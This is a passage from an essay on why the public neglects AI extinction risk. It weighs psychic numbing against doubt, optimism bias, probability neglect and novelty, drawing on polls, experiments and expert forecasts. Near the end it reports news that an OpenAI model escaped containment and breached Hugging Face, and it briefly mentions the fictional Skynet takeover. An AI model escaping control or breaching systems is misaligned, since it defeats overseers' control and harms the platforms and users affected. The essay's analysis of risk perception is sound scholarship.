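The rest of the ranking doesn't follow the number of deaths. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about inequality or mental health, although such weapons could kill far more people. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that worries about global security helped the weapons messages. They attribute the poor results of existential risk messages to other causes, including a lack of personal experience to connect the risk to and a tendency to avoid reminders of one's own death. That tendency resembles Lifton's numbing more than Slovic's.

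One sentence about an AI therapist that made a user doubt reality lowered the average score for the mental-health theme. Without it, the score would have been about zero, neither liked nor disliked. Each theme had only three messages, so a different choice of sentences could have changed the order of the themes.

The researchers are also campaigners, who argue in the same paper that the public must be mobilised to demand regulation of AI. They measured which messages people preferred, not what anyone did afterwards. Because the method forces a choice, one message has to rank last even if every message would persuade some people to sign. The result is a reason to expect appeals about extinction to do poorly, but it provides little evidence of how much action they would produce on their own.

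### The deaths of single teenagers

The best evidence for numbing in the case of AI comes from public reactions to the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout, even after the 2023 statement on extinction risk, the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the international summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides connected to AI, including Adam Raine's. In focus groups, participants repeatedly brought up Raine and another teenager, Sewell Setzer, as examples of the worst that AI could do.

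One death apparently moved people more than a warning about everyone's death, as Slovic's account predicts. This response also resembles the identifiable victim effect, which has replicated poorly.

But the two cases differ in more than the number of victims. Raine had died, whereas extinction is a forecast that many people doubt. He was a child, and parents could imagine losing their own in the same way. His family's lawsuit gave the public a company to blame and a specific wrong to put right. The story was also in the news when the searches rose, and people search for what they have just read about. Few would think to search for "AI extinction" even if the idea frightened them, and a search may reflect curiosity as much as distress.

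The comparison also does not test numbing directly. If compassion falls as victims multiply, a report of a hundred similar suicides should disturb people less than the report about Raine did, but the search data include no such case. In the message test, messages about children did well as a group, and plain statements of risk worked better than vivid storytelling. If a single victim's story were what moved people, storytelling should have worked better.

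Trippenbach and colleagues explain the reaction by availability (people judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind) and by people's interest in anything they can relate to their own lives. Both explanations would work equally well for an accident with a thousand victims, provided that people had seen it happen. A death is not always necessary either. The panic of September 2026, which was about extinction, began with a researcher's resignation post.

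### Skynet and the finite pool of worry

Many people have seen a fictional AI catastrophe at the cinema. In the *Terminator* films, an AI called Skynet becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war to destroy humanity. Writers disagree about whether such stories make people worry too much about AI or too little.

In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) think people worry too much about superintelligent AI. They compare Skynet to the Siberian tiger, which attracts far more public concern than the endangered sandy blind mole-rat. They call Skynet a "charismatic" threat because its drama frightens people without giving them any new evidence that it is likely. They accept that ChatGPT's abilities justify a little more worry about superintelligent AI, but conjecture that films account for part of the increase in worry.

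Agar and Vilaça combine this with the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a finite pool of worry, so more worry about one danger leaves less for the rest. They fear that Skynet draws worry away from climate change, which has no villain and, for people in rich countries, often looks like bad weather.

In 2023, YouGov found more Americans concerned about climate change ending humanity than about AI doing so. When YouGov limited people to three causes in 2025, 34% chose climate change and 16% chose AI. Only 2% chose an alien invasion and 3% a zombie apocalypse, although Hollywood has made many films about both. Agar and Vilaça could argue that even 16% is more worry than AI deserves, but they don't estimate how much it does deserve.

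The finite pool of worry may be more useful for explaining why AI gets little priority. People can tell a pollster that every danger on a list concerns them, and in 2023 one in ten Americans was concerned about all nine causes of extinction. The 2025 poll limited people to three choices. In that poll, 56% of Democrats picked climate change and 12% picked AI, compared with 12% and 18% of Republicans. Democrats may have left AI out because they picked another danger instead, without being any less worried about AI. The poll can't confirm that their worry itself was limited, since the pollster set the limit of three.

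The opposing view is that films make an AI takeover look unreal. Trippenbach and colleagues grant that *The Matrix* and *Terminator* help audiences picture a loss of control. But they argue that killer robots and charismatic heroes make the danger seem to belong with superhero villains and not in serious debate. Yudkowsky had a similar suspicion about films in which someone always saves the world.

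Both sides accept that fiction can increase concern. Agar and Vilaça mention *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 film about an abrupt ice age that raised concern about the climate despite its implausible science. Trippenbach and colleagues cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. They think it worked because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, while viewers of *Terminator* had no comparable event to recall.

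Neither paper tests its claim about AI films. An experiment could show *Terminator* to a random half of a group, then ask everyone how likely an AI takeover is and how much it worries them. If Agar and Vilaça are right, those who saw the film should worry more. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right, they should find a takeover harder to believe. Both could happen, because a film can make people remember a danger without taking it seriously.

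## Doubt, optimism bias, probability neglect and novelty as rival explanations

Many people who give AI catastrophe little attention may think it won't happen. Their doubt can be a reasoned judgement, unlike numbing, which is a failure to respond to a danger. Someone who puts the odds at one in a million, for example, has good reason to worry more about health care.

### Doubt

Four AI researchers from Google and two Montreal universities argued in the magazine Noema that AI is "extremely unlikely" to cause human extinction, though they accept that it could. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that one species usually drives another to extinction by competing for its resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and argue that AI does none of these. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and networks, so a superintelligent system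 would have reason to keep people alive. It could do without them only if machines ran the whole supply chain, from mining to chip-making, and robotics is developing more slowly than software. An AI that controlled weapons of mass destruction could kill enormous numbers of people, but governments would first have to build such systems. Richards and colleagues call these stages "checkpoints", where people could see the danger growing and intervene.

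Richards and colleagues also object to ranking risks by the size of the loss alone. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, multiplying it by any probability above zero still gives infinity, so it outranks every other problem. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. Societies don't apply this reasoning to asteroids, and spend little on preventing an impact that could end humanity. Richards and colleagues would continue some research on extinction from AI but not make it a global priority.

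Their argument relies on people stopping at the checkpoints. Companies and armies may have strong reasons to keep going, and an AI that needs people now could cooperate until it no longer needs them. The comparison with Pascal's wager also works only if the probability of catastrophe is tiny, because a 5% or 10% chance justifies concern without infinite stakes.

Experts don't agree on whether the chance of AI catastrophe is tiny. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the wording encouraged alarming answers. The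 survey team replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that four versions of the question had produced similar medians, three of 5% and one of 10%.

Newer estimates are just as far apart. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of experts estimated in May and June 2026 the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the prediction platform Metaculus, where the mean forecast in March 2026 was 5% for extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. It also lists an estimate below 0.01% from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI. In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance that AI kills everyone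 within a decade above 10%.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that no data support that last figure. There are no past extinctions by AI from which to calculate a rate. But the lack of data is equally a problem for anyone confident that the risk is negligible.

Some expert doubt may come from unfamiliarity. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts know little about the core concepts of AI safety. Yet disagreement can persist after long discussion. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 forecasters and specialists discussed their disagreements. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Participants each spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project, so lack of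 engagement is a poor explanation for the gap.

Researchers can also take the risk seriously without making it their main concern. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in mid-2024 what one thing worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. The question did not measure how likely respondents thought each risk was, so someone who gives extinction a 5% chance could still answer "misinformation".

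Among the general public, numbing should weaken concern less when a disaster's toll is small, whereas people who doubt the power of AI should discount accidents of any size. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The public's estimate was 35%, well below the experts' median of 62%. Because respondents were judging the event's likelihood, not how upsetting it would be, this gap looks more like doubt than numbness.

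The public isn't especially doubtful about extinction. Rethink Priorities' median estimate was about 15%, higher than the AI researchers' 5%. But 15% may still be too low to make extinction a top priority, since the median threshold in Coleman and colleagues' experiment was 20%. Someone who puts the risk at 15% and would prioritize it only at 20% can rank health care higher without being numb. Comparing the estimate with the threshold is unreliable, though, because they came from different samples and the threshold was much lower among people who had first considered a smaller disaster.

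*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) examines whether argument changes such estimates. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a Harvard lecture by Nate Soares, co-author with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, and the physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him before the audience asked questions. The paper compares anonymous answers from the 89 people who could be matched across identical surveys before and after the event. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%.

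Those medians make the change look larger than it was. People chose from broad bands such as 40–60%, and 61% of them chose the same band twice. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. Numbness that depends only on the death toll can't explain the increase.

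The audience had chosen to attend a lecture about human extinction, and their first estimates were already ten times the researchers' median. The study had no comparison group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the study's two authors. The surveys didn't measure whether anyone later donated or wrote to a legislator.

Doubt about the risk can't explain why most voters who think extinction from AI is likely still don't rank AI among their top issues.

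### Optimism bias

A person may accept that a danger is real but expect it to happen to somebody else. In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980), the psychologist Neil Weinstein found that students, on average, thought themselves more likely than their classmates to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. The neuroscientist Tali Sharot, in *The Optimism Bias* (2011), defines the bias as the difference between what a person expects and what then happens, which requires no comparison with other people.

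Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn (2011) objected that Weinstein's method can show optimism where there is none. Suppose a disease will strike five people in a hundred, and everyone knows whether they will get it. Asked to compare their risk with the average on a scale from −3 to +3, the 95 healthy people might correctly answer −1, since their risk is zero and the average is only 5%. The other five answer +3, the top of the scale. The group's average is −0.8, which looks like optimism although nobody has made a mistake. The objection weakens the evidence for unrealistic optimism, especially about rare misfortunes, but it doesn't prove that people are realistic.

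Polls about jobs show a similar gap between self and others. In March 2026, 70% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would probably reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. Only 30% of employed adults were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21%. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor who worked on the poll, said people seem more willing to predict a tougher job market than to picture themselves losing out.

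Harris and Hahn's reasoning applies here too. If AI eliminated one job in ten, there would be fewer opportunities, yet nine workers in ten would be right to think their own job safe. The two questions also measured different things, a prediction about the labour market and concern about oneself. And people weren't uniformly optimistic about themselves, since 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% a year earlier.

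Nobody can consistently expect AI to kill everyone and also expect to survive, though an old person could expect to die before it happens. The optimism that Weinstein measured, expecting to fare better than others, should therefore reduce worry about extinction less than worry about disasters with survivors, such as mass unemployment or a takeover that leaves a few people comfortable. Compassion fade predicts the opposite, because extinction would have more victims.

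Sharot's version of optimism bias could still apply, because people might underestimate a danger to everyone, including themselves. No one can tell whether they do, because the true probability is unknown. But the public's median estimate is higher than the researchers', and the newcomers at Harvard readily accepted bad news. Neither result suggests stubborn optimism about extinction.

### Probability neglect

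The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that when an outcome provokes strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and largely ignore how likely it is. They may then demand expensive protection against an unlikely danger, and governments may provide it. Terrorism was one of his main examples. People can easily picture an attack, and when they do, telling them the odds are very low does little to calm them.

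Sunstein drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, published as *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked participants how much they would pay to avoid either a 1% or a 99% chance of a bad outcome. For some, the outcome was losing $20, and for others it was a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median answers were:

| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
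|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

As the probability rose from 1% to 99%, the price participants would pay to avoid losing the money rose 18-fold, while the price they would pay to avoid the shock less than doubled. At 1%, they would pay seven times as much to avoid the shock as to avoid losing the money, but at 99% they would pay more to avoid losing the money. The participants only imagined these outcomes, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have paid to avoid a real shock.

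Under probability neglect, people who find extinction by AI as vivid and frightening as an electric shock should overreact to it rather than neglect it. A 1% chance should alarm them almost as much as a 20% chance, and they should demand action even when experts call the danger remote. Probability neglect can produce indifference only if the outcome stirs no feeling and people round a small chance down to zero. Numbing, or something else, must then explain the lack of feeling. Rounding down may describe the many people who put the chance of extinction from AI at about 1%, but it hardly describes those who put it at 15% or more.

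People also don't ignore the likelihood of extinction altogether. Of the nine causes in YouGov's 2023 poll, respondents generally worried more about the ones they thought were more likely.

People respond too weakly to probability when they divide money among several threats. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, ran experiments with 2,072 participants in total. Each participant played the director of an organisation with $100 million to spend on three independent threats to humanity. Participants learned how likely each disaster was and how much the money would reduce that probability, and had to minimise the chance that any of the three would occur.

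Humanity has to survive every threat, so the chances of surviving each one multiply, and the same percentage-point increase raises the overall chance more when it applies to the deadlier threat. Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of surviving one threat and an 80% chance of surviving another, and that spending the whole budget on either would raise that chance by 15 percentage points. Spending everything on the deadlier threat gives an overall chance of 0.35 × 0.80, or 28%. An even split gives about 24%, and spending everything on the milder threat gives 19%.

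Elga and colleagues proved that the best strategy is to spend first on the threat with the lowest ratio of the current chance of surviving it to the amount each dollar improves that chance. Participants spread the money too evenly. In the first experiment, they averaged 1.03 on a measure of evenness, compared with 0.83 for the best allocations. The measure runs from 0, when one threat gets everything, to about 1.10, when three threats get equal shares. Participants gave more to threats that money could reduce easily, but didn't give enough to those that humanity was least likely to survive. Rewording the task to emphasise the chances of survival didn't correct this.

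The error seems different from the one Sunstein described. The participants were working with percentages on a screen, and difficulty with the multiplication explains their choices better than strong emotion does. An even split can give a threat too much money as easily as too little, and it would underfund AI only if AI is among the likelier causes of disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert attributes about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid.

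### Novelty

AI has never killed off a species, so people who judge danger by remembered examples (the availability heuristic) have none to draw on. Yudkowsky illustrates this heuristic with studies of floods. People often refuse flood insurance even when subsidies make it much cheaper than the risk warrants. Kates suggested in 1962 that people on flood plains are "prisoners of their experience" who treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Burton and colleagues reported in 1978 that dams and levees made floods rarer but created a false sense of security, so people took fewer precautions. The floods that still came did so much more damage that the average yearly cost rose.

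The flood studies concern property more than mass death, and people neglected the danger anyway. If novelty explains this neglect, people should be indifferent to any unprecedented accident, even one with a single victim, and should become more concerned once they have seen an example. Numbing that depends only on the number of victims predicts neither. But novelty poorly explains the cases that interested Slovic, since the world had seen many genocides before Darfur and still did little.

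Memorable examples needn't be real or frightening. Roy-Stang and Davies point out that repeated headlines about existential risk could make people think AI is more dangerous than it is, while companies that keep advertising their products as safe could have the opposite effect. So availability explains neglect only when nothing else has taken the place of direct experience.

Jonathan Wiener, a scholar of law and risk, treats novelty and numbing as complementary explanations. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), he attributes the neglect of rare catastrophes to their psychological unavailability, "mass numbing" to huge numbers of victims, and the weakness of legal deterrents. A company has less to fear from a lawsuit if the disaster would bankrupt it or leave nobody alive to sue it. The first two causes can operate in sequence, so that a person doesn't think of the danger because nothing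 brings it to mind, and then feels little when somebody mentions billions of deaths. If Wiener is right, evidence for novelty doesn't count against numbing, and an experiment would have to vary a disaster's familiarity and death toll separately to distinguish their effects.

Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, because experts rely less on personal experience. The estimates for an AI accident that kills 50 people fit this expectation, but the estimates for extinction don't.

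The AI incidents of 2026 gave people something to remember. *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (Axios, 2026), published on 27 July, refers to the previous week's news that an OpenAI model had escaped containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. A month later, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

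Worry was already widespread before the summer's incidents, so they can't have created it, though they may have added to it. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% of Americans told YouGov in October 2025 that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Quinnipiac's figures on jobs and daily life had also worsened by March 2026. The polls before and after the incidents asked different questions, so they don't show how much worry the incidents added.

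Even a rise on an identical question would be hard to interpret, because the breach, the resignation and industry leaders' calls for a slowdown came within about two months of one another. The breach was also evidence that AI systems can get out of control, so a doubter could reasonably have raised their estimate without being swayed by a vivid memory. Pollsters could distinguish availability from a revised judgement by asking again once the story has left the news. Worry caused by availability should fade with the memory, while a revised judgement should last until new evidence changes it.

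The flood studies also suggest that AI incidents could make people complacent. Someone who hears about a hacked website, and sees life continue as before, may assume this is the worst AI can do.
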